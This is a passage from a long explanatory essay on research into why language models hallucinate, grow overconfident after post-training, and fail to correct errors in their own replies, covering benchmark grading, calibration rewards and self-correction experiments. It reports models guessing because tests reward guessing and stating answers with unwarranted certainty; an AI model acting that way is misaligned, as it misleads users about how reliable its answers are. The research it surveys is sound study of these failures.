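*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, offers the most developed rival to the missing-check explanation. It starts from gaps in what a model has learned. A model that names Maxwell as a paper's author may never have read who wrote it, and rereading its answer wouldn't supply the name. The paper argues that pretraining produces some falsehoods for statistical reasons, even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests give a guess a better expected score than "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

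### From sorting statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. For example, in a set of statements about birthdays, half might be true and come from the training text, while the other half give wrong dates picked at random. Any language model can sort these statements by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and rejecting the rest. One person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is about 0.27%.

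How badly the model sorts sets a minimum on how often it writes something false:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

The proof has two cases, because sorting can go wrong in two ways. The model may accept a false statement, which means it gave the statement a fairly high probability, and it will write the statement with that same probability. Or it may reject a true one. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Few of the rejected statements are true, and each true one gets very little probability, so most of the total must fall on false ones. The factor of two appears because the sorting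 error averages over the two halves of the pile, while the writing error adds the two effects together.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This probability is just under the cut-off, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and its sorting error is one half. With V = 1, E = 364 and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

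The result is only useful when plausible errors far outnumber valid responses. A yes-or-no question has one of each, so V/E is 1 and the minimum drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple choice. The result also needs a small δ, which pretraining encourages. If the model gave its accepted statements too much probability in total, scaling them all down would match the text better, and training tends to find such a simple adjustment. The proof also assumes error-free training text. Real text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

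### Birthdays that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but no such pattern links a person's name to their birthday. If the date is missing from the training text, the model can only guess which dates are wrong and which is right.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this happens. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next sighting will be a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions, as long as the questions cover the same mix of people as the text. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many others the text left out, and the model may still get those single-appearance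 birthdays right.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, depends on the number N of birthday statements in the training text. It is about 12 percentage points for a million statements and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the rule without corrections is a good approximation only when there is a great deal of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum error rate.

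Adding expressions of doubt to the training text doesn't remove the problem. The theorem already covers text that has no errors and in which writers often say "I don't know". Suppose half of the sentences about obscure people's birthdays give the date, and the other half say the writer doesn't know it. A model that matches this text will abstain about half the time when asked about people it has never read about, and invent dates the rest of the time. It would invent fewer dates if the text contained more abstentions. But writers abstain when they lack the fact themselves, so the model can learn little from their abstentions about which facts it lacks (the hidden-information problem again).

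So finished text can't fully explain hallucination. A base model would still invent birthdays even if its training text included every doubt that writers had deleted. But the theorem doesn't refute any of the three claims about checking. It supports the claim that the model cannot check a missing birthday, at least without a search engine. It leaves the question open for other errors, because it only sets a minimum error rate, which is zero where a model perfectly sorts valid statements from errors. GPT-4 rejected its own false factor of 9677 when asked about it separately, so that error needs another explanation, and a good candidate is that the model never started a check. The theorem also doesn't cover tone, so it can't explain why a model states a guess without an "I think".

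Some errors fit both accounts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. They attribute this to a poor model rather than a missing fact, partly because models read words in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. In the theorem's terms, R1 is a better sorter, but one could equally say that V3 left out a step that would have exposed its mistake.

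### Why guessing survives post-training

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also match ordinary text very poorly, so its δ would be large. To stop a model from inventing birthdays, post-training has to make it abstain more often than the writers it learned from. Better accuracy alone won't be enough because, as OpenAI points out, some questions have no answer that a model could find.

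Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but abstaining may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero. A model that guesses birthdays with a 1 in 365 chance of being right would therefore outscore one that abstains, averaging one point over 365 questions while giving users 364 false dates.

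A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)L on average. This is better than zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L), the break-even confidence. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the sums come out as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
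| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 breaks even at 67%.)

Some school exams have long worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the threshold in each question's instructions, so that one model can do best at every threshold by abstaining more as it rises. If the penalty is secret, whether a cautious model ranks above a bold one will depend on a number neither was given. They also want mainstream benchmarks to make this change, since a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

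The same arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose a check reveals that the model's best answer has only a 30% chance of being right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model should give that answer anyway, so the check doesn't improve its score. With a penalty of 1 point, answering would lose 0.4 points on average, and the model can use the check to avoid that loss by abstaining. Right-or-wrong grading does reward a check that replaces a wrong answer with a right one. It can therefore explain why models ignore their doubts, but it doesn't explain well why they make errors they could have found and fixed.

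How much benchmarks shape models is hard to establish, because a benchmark measures a finished model and developers train with their own rewards. Experiments that change the reward are better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave some credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, and adjusting the credit shifted the balance between accuracy and errors. Models do respond to this incentive, which makes it more plausible that they keep guessing because "I don't know" usually earns no credit.

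### Confidence before and after post-training

Overconfidence needs a separate explanation, because a model can guess and still make clear that it is guessing. Base models have trained mostly on finished text, so if such text made models overconfident, they should already be overconfident.

Language models' internal probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the models could see all the options, labelled with letters, their calibration was good and improved with size. Charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but visibly worse calibrated after reinforcement learning.

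*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why learning to predict text would teach a model how often it is right. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict the text better by moving a little probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and pretraining will probably produce such an easy improvement. But to make this adjustment, the model has to know before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer.

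To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. This fits the theory, since a model can't easily predict which answer its reasoning will lead to. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

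*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of error. Together, the two changes raised the average error from about 6 points to 22. The increase varied widely, from about 5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 36 in the smallest Gemma 3.

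They also found that models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed a smaller bias of the same kind. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident. But the researchers chose the answers, and presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own, including ones it would never have picked. Its confidence in the four options should have totaled 100%, but the total was between about 200% and 315%. The model seems to give more confidence to any answer in the assistant's turn, much as the model with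 the two boxes favors any choice that looks like the expert's.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of post-training on a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, without fixing the underlying problem. This agrees with the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict text, as pretraining does. But the result doesn't show that the ordinary example answers that worried Schulman and Goldberg are harmless, because the experiment's data included exercises in judging answers, which ordinary examples lack.

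The lost calibration is often recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by changing its temperature, a single setting that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to correct a post-trained model's confidence using that of a base model, which can come from another company. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

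*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 was asked for its confidence, the percentages it gave were much better calibrated than its internal probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse in the six newer models. They compared stated percentages with the probability that the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. The stated percentages were worse calibrated in every model after post-training, and in the base models too. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, calibration error was 4 points by the internal measure and 52 points by the stated percentage.

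This is a better case for blaming finished text. Pretraining leaves the model with a usable internal sense of its own reliability, but the text gives it few examples of writers turning such a sense into a number. (It may also just be bad at picking numbers. An untrained forecaster would have some trouble too.)

### Who taught models to sound sure?

Most people judge a chatbot's confidence by its wording and never ask it for a percentage. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023 and found that only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt unless the prompt asked for it. When it did, most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

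Zhou and colleagues traced the preference to a late stage of training. In a family of GPT-3 models, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", than expressions of certainty. The version trained on human feedback did the opposite. This training uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. The researchers gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that differed only in their opening words. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

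In the human choices behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So raters seem to dislike hedges without especially liking expressions of certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and part of it may be because the hedged answers were worse, since people and models tend to hedge when they know less. Even so, reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, because the model gets slightly more reward each time it drops a hedge.

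An answer can sound confident simply because it has no hedge. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Finished text and human raters therefore both push models towards plain statements, which readers take as a sign of knowledge. But the base models in this study leaned towards hedges when asked to express their confidence, so they had evidently learned from finished text how to sound unsure.

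*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers optimise for accuracy and seldom measure calibration, so training erodes it unnoticed. If that is right, rewarding calibration should restore it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for both correctness and calibration. The model gave an answer and a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − *q*)² points and a wrong one earned −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score well if only calibration were rewarded. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the average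 is *p* whatever confidence the model states.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. With the right-or-wrong reward, it got 63.0% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.37. That error matches the 37% of answers it got wrong, as it would if the model claimed to be almost completely certain of every answer. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after training with the new reward. The new reward improved calibration a lot, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still not very trustworthy.

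The base model's error of 0.40 also means that it already stated far too much confidence before any reward training, so right-or-wrong training didn't create most of the problem. On the training task, right-or-wrong training even reduced calibration error, from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because the model got more answers right while remaining sure of nearly all of them.

This starting point can limit what a better reward achieves. If a model nearly always outputs "95% confident", the reward has little chance to reinforce a lower figure such as "40%". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples with a wide range of well-calibrated confidence levels.

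Rewarding calibration also doesn't stop a model from guessing. A birthday guess with a stated confidence of 1/365 still scores slightly above zero, so the user would get an invented date with an accurate confidence level.

### Which errors could a missing check explain?

Nobody seems to have divided a released model's errors among these causes, so it is only possible to apportion them by kind.

Missing checks best explain mistakes in arithmetic, counting and logic where the model already has everything it needs to find the error. Examples are the false factors of 9677 and, probably, the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Grading explains these mistakes poorly, because correcting them would have raised the model's score. The statistical argument covers only the mistakes that the model can't recognise as errors.

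When a model gives a false birthday for an obscure person, whether a missing check explains the error depends on the model's tools. Without a search engine, the model can't find the date by re-examining its guess, so the error comes from a gap in the training text and an incentive to guess. If the model has a search engine and doesn't use it, the error comes from a failure to check. A popular misconception is harder for the model to catch on its own, because it would be testing the claim against the text it learned the claim from, though an outside source might expose the error.

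When a model's internal probability for an answer is low and it answers anyway, a check would add little, because the model already has the information that should have stopped it. The way models are graded explains this behavior better than their training on finished text does. A reminder to check would help only if the model also acted on the result.

Damani and colleagues came close to separating the causes of overconfident wording. They asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, which is a kind of check, before stating its confidence. This reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip the analysis, the error was 0.09. In this one small model, the reward mattered far more than the analysis. Some of the base model's initial confidence may still have come from finished text.

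## Do models lack the ability to check, or only the habit?

A missing check can explain a wrong sum only if the model could have done the check. Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to test when models have this ability, by showing a model the same error in two places.

### The same error in two places

In one version of the test, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds, "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's 3 but stops without correcting the 3 in its own reply.

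The benchmark has three sets of errors. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") pairs 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, Tsui had GPT-4.1 plant one mistake in each of 1,313 worked solutions to school maths problems. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, in which a language model made its own mistakes. One of these problems asks how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The solution wrongly halves the number of ways to order each five-member party, from 120 to 60, and arrives at 7,200 instead of 28,800.

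Tsui measures how often a model reaches the right final answer despite the error, and defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had already had some training in self-correction, correctly answered 55.6% of the school problems when the error was the user's and 36.3% when it was the model's own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 34.7% (1 − 0.363/0.556). The original model scored 65.2% and 1.9%, a blind spot of 97%.

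The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models answering without a reasoning trace. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including a third condition in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Error set | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
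| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had average blind spots of 41.4% and 52.5%. Four of the open models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them.

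A model that corrects a user's 1 + 1 = 3 can evidently add, so inability doesn't explain why it leaves the same error in its own reply. But the two conditions also differ in where the error appears. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, whether or not it has noticed the mistake. When the error is planted in the model's own reply, that text has usually reached an answer already, so the natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from the reply already being finished, rather than from the model treating its own text as more reliable.

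### What closes the gap

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. The models therefore already had what they needed to correct these errors.

"Wait", however, implies that something is wrong, and every given answer in this benchmark is wrong. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model can get those right just by rejecting the given answer and choosing the other number. That shortcut doesn't work for the school problems, where the model has to produce the right number, and there "Wait" raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%. Because the benchmark includes no correct answers, it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon one.

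The Qwen3 models provide some of the best evidence that models lack the habit of checking, because the same model can answer with or without a reasoning trace. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy without a trace and 84.3% with one. When Tsui left the trace off and added "Wait", accuracy was 86.8%. The model's weights were the same in all three cases.

Tsui also triggered corrections without changing the text. As a model reads, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's reply. Tsui then subtracted the user-message activations from the reply activations and averaged the differences across errors. When the error was in the model's reply, Tsui subtracted a multiple of this average from the activations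 in one layer, to make the model process the error more like one in the user's message.

When Tsui subtracted three times the direction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting five times the direction raised it to 31.4%. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction left accuracy below 3%. For Qwen2.5 7B, subtracting five times the direction raised accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%. At five times, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting an error, as if the user had written its earlier words. Both models still did better when the error really was in the user's message (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen).

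"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work differently, perhaps through associations that Tsui suspects the word gained in pretraining. So a model may fail to start a check for at least two reasons: the error appears in its own turn, and nothing in the text so far prompts a check.

### Is the training data to blame?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example answers used in post-training, which rarely contain correction markers. To test this, he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that do contain them. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

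Part of the 76% improvement comes from the formula, which gives a smaller blind spot when the model does worse on errors in the user's message. After the fine-tuning, accuracy on those errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on the school problems. If accuracy had not fallen, the blind spots would have been about 22% and 44%, instead of 9% and 35%. Most of the improvement is still real, because the blind spots were 83% and 97% before the fine-tuning.

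Tsui also ran the fine-tuning with the correction content removed from the traces. He concludes that this content accounts for a large share of the improvement, which implies that the model improved somewhat without it. He attributes the remaining improvement to solutions that still rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is a bit like making and correcting a mistake. He may be right, but training on worked solutions could also make a model less inclined to stop at the first answer, whether or not they contain corrections.

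Showing that correction data removes the blind spot doesn't prove that a lack of such data caused it. The Qwen3 models were trained on reasoning with plenty of self-correction, yet they still have a large blind spot when they answer without a reasoning trace. A shortage of corrections in the training data as a whole can't explain this. Models seem to learn separately for each format whether corrections belong there.

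Chen, Su and Chiang (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked whether models fail to correct their own errors because of the labels that mark who is speaking. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, by placing the same wrong claim in the agent's own thoughts, in a user's message or in the output of a tool. If an agent corrects the claim under one label but not under another, the label must be the reason, because the claim hasn't changed.

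The user and assistant labels mean little to a model before post-training, so an explanation based on labels is partly an explanation based on data. But the cause could be something in the data other than missing corrections. In example conversations, users are sometimes wrong and the assistant almost never is, so a model could learn that text after the assistant's marker is reliable. It would then be making the same mistake as the player in the two-box game, who trusts a choice because an expert normally makes it.

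*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) traces the blind spot to the process of generating text. In its theory, an error is a disturbance that can grow or fade as the model writes, and a quantity ρ measures which it does. The blind spot is supposed to occur when ρ is at least 1. According to the paper's formula, a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since one table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models, but the separate figures for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%.

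A more basic objection is that Tsui planted the error in both conditions of the main experiment, and the model only read it. An explanation based on what happens when a model writes an error therefore can't account for the difference between the two conditions.

### Correction before post-training

If pretraining text contains few corrections, a model that has had only pretraining might be expected to make very few. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this with OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. The study used 40 checkpoints, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, and six sets of questions on maths, code, logic and trivia. Essential AI gave each checkpoint a question and faulty working that ended in "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue.

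Models recovered from at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set when the faulty working came from another source, and in 154 when it was the checkpoint's own. The behaviour appeared early in training. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that had read only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its eventual total, continued after "Wait," by noting that 42.6 is not a whole number, then started the problem again.

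A combination counted if it had at least one success, and the sets of the models' own errors had between 41 and 988 questions. A model that changes its answer without finding the fault will sometimes get the right one by chance, so the 154 combinations out of 240 that counted met a low standard. But those sets contained only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, so they were unusually hard. The gap between 231 and 154 doesn't measure a blind spot for the same reason.

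As pretraining went on, models more often stated that their earlier working was wrong. The correlation between how often they did this and the logarithm of the computing power used in training was between 0.49 and 0.88, depending on the question set. For getting the right answer, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.69. So the models became more likely to question their own work without becoming equally good at correcting it.

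Essential AI also compared three endings to faulty working that another model had written for school maths problems: no trigger, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". It found that the accuracy with "Wait," roughly followed a simple rule:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − *e*) × (accuracy with no trigger)

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the model goes on to point out an error, and the last accuracy counts only right answers that the model reached without pointing one out. So "Wait," adds almost nothing unless the model then points out an error, in which case it does about as well as when the text already contains an admission of error. Since *e* rose with pretraining, much of the improvement came from models starting to correct errors more often. Even with no trigger, later checkpoints recovered from more of the errors.

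Essential AI was surprised to find this much self-correction in models trained on ordinary web text. If checking is rare in that text, the result is evidence against the idea that its rarity leaves models unable to check. The rarity may instead keep the habit weak, so that the model needs a "Wait," to start checking. Essential AI didn't vary the training text, so its results can't show which pages the models learned self-correction from, or whether they would have learned it from pages with no corrections.

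### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors often fall on problems that the model could have solved, but a model's own errors tend to fall where it is weak, and there is much less evidence that it has a hidden ability to check those. Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given to maths and factual questions, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%. When Tsui left out the two sources with the hardest maths problems, the models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5% of the remaining maths errors. These percentages are rough because each sample had only 64 to 274 errors.

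Tsui treats these success rates as a lower bound on ability, because a model might know enough to correct an error and still fail to do so in a user's message. Some of the successes could also be lucky second attempts. Even allowing for both, the contrast is large. Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of the school problems when a user's message contained a planted error, but on only about 6% of the maths problems when the message contained one of the model's own errors. The maths problems it had got wrong were harder, which may be why it rarely corrected them. A model of this size that gets an easy step wrong probably lacks the habit of checking, but it seems unable to correct most of the errors it makes unprompted.

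Larger models don't necessarily correct more of their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the most accurate, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of its answers right, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which are harder to undo. This would hold whatever the training text looked like. (A model with so few errors also gives the least reliable percentage.)

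The same comparison suggests that detecting an error and correcting it are separate skills. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, three times as many as it corrected. The Claude model detected only 10.1%, so it must have corrected many of its errors just by solving the problem again. Asking the models to locate the error, and giving them that location as a hint, made both worse at correcting it.

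### Why asking for a second look often failed

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, summarise it as showing that models struggle to verify their own reasoning without an outside signal, and that their accuracy often falls when they try to correct it. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to correct themselves successfully on general tasks. It made exceptions for models given reliable outside feedback, models fine-tuned on a lot of data, and tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that break down into parts.

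These findings seem to contradict Tsui's, but they come from a different kind of test. A model that reviews all its answers can spoil right ones as well as repair wrong ones. If it gets a share *A* of the questions right, then repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − *A*)*r* − *As*. A model that starts at 90% and repairs 30% of its errors gains 3 points, but it loses that gain if it also spoils one in 30 of its right answers. In Tsui's benchmark every answer is wrong, so *A* is zero and the model has no right answers to spoil.

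Models can make their answers worse by reviewing them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without reasoning traces reviewed their own answers. The review made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model found a fault that wasn't there. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where most answers were right to begin with.

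So the models lacked the ability to tell when an answer needed changing, as well as the habit of looking again. Samanta and colleagues removed the need for that judgment in tests of eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They had each model write its reasoning one step at a time, then used the known answers to identify the problems it got wrong. The model had to find its first faulty step, and a program sent it back to continue from the step before. This produced gains of 15 to 31%. The models corrected fewer of the wrong solutions when they had to find the error in the same reasoning written as continuous text.

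Many models can therefore find and repair some of their errors once they know an answer is wrong, but here the researchers supplied that knowledge. The result was more modest when the models had to judge their own answers. The method then matched or outperformed other self-correction methods that rewrite the whole response.

One practical response is to have the model review its answer in a new session, where the answer appears as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this. The idea follows from Tsui's results, although *Cross-Context Review* doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session might help a model notice more real errors, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge for telling them from imaginary ones.

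The bigger change since 2023 is in how developers train models. The early failures came mostly from prompting models that nobody had trained to correct themselves. Reasoning models do much of their checking as they write, before they commit to an answer, and Tsui found that their blind spots were small or negative. A version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the school problems when the error was in its own reply (91.6%) than in the user's message (88.9%). *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that prompted self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models take a long time over it and gain little, presumably because they have already done most of the checking they can.

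## What happens when mistakes, corrections and missing thoughts are added to the training text?

Tsui's fine-tuning test started from a model already trained on a large part of the web, so it can't show how a model would behave if its training text had contained no corrections. Testing that requires two models whose training text differs only in whether it includes corrections. Ye and colleagues trained such models from scratch on maths problems generated by a program, which let them control every mistake.

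### A world with one kind of mistake

The problems read like very odd school exercises. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at a school is the sum of the two. Several more quantities are defined this way, and the task is to find one of them. The solution works out one quantity per sentence.

The problems need no common sense and very little arithmetic. Numbers run from 0 to 22 and then start again at 0, so 17 + 13 is 7. The hard part is working out the order of the steps, because a solver can only calculate a quantity after finding everything it depends on. The program can produce solutions with over 90 trillion different structures, far too many to memorise.

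A model typically goes wrong by starting on a quantity too early. Every sentence in a solution opens by naming a quantity ("Define Film Studios as"), and the model sometimes writes this opening before it has found both numbers it needs to add. It can't erase the words, and if it trained only on correct solutions, its training text contained no abandoned sentences, so it finishes the sentence with a number anyway.

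To make retry data, text in which a correction immediately follows each wrong step, the program sometimes named a quantity that wasn't ready and then wrote a special marker, [BACK], to take it back. In simplified form, a solution might begin:

> Define Film Studios as [BACK]. Define Daypacks as p; so p = 17.

The researchers set how often false starts appeared. At a rate of 50%, half of the steps had at least one false start, and some had several in a row. Every model trained on the same number of tokens. False starts make a solution longer, so the models given retry data trained on fewer problems.

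Models trained on retry data still did better. In the medium set, the training problems took up to 15 operations to solve and the hardest test problems took 23. Accuracy on those hardest problems rose from 78% with error-free text to about 94% with retry data at the 50% rate. In a harder set, with training problems of up to 21 operations and test problems of up to 32, it rose from about 85% to about 94%. On problems no longer than the ones in training, the model trained on error-free text already scored over 99%. The corrections therefore helped on problems longer than those in training, where that model made more mistakes.

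### Why the model didn't learn to make mistakes

Text full of false starts could easily teach a model to make them. One precaution is masking, where the model reads the wrong words but isn't trained to predict them. Ye and colleagues found masking unnecessary. At the 50% rate, average accuracy over all the tests was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it.

At an error rate of 20%, a training solution with 20 steps contains about five false starts, but the trained model made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems. A correct step follows 80% of the time in the training text, so a model that mostly picks the most likely continuation will pick the correct one. The same can hold at an error rate of 50%, because there may be eight wrong quantities to name and only two right ones, which makes each right one more likely than any of the wrong ones. At that rate the model made two to four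 false starts per problem, and masking reduced the number. The model's solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps.

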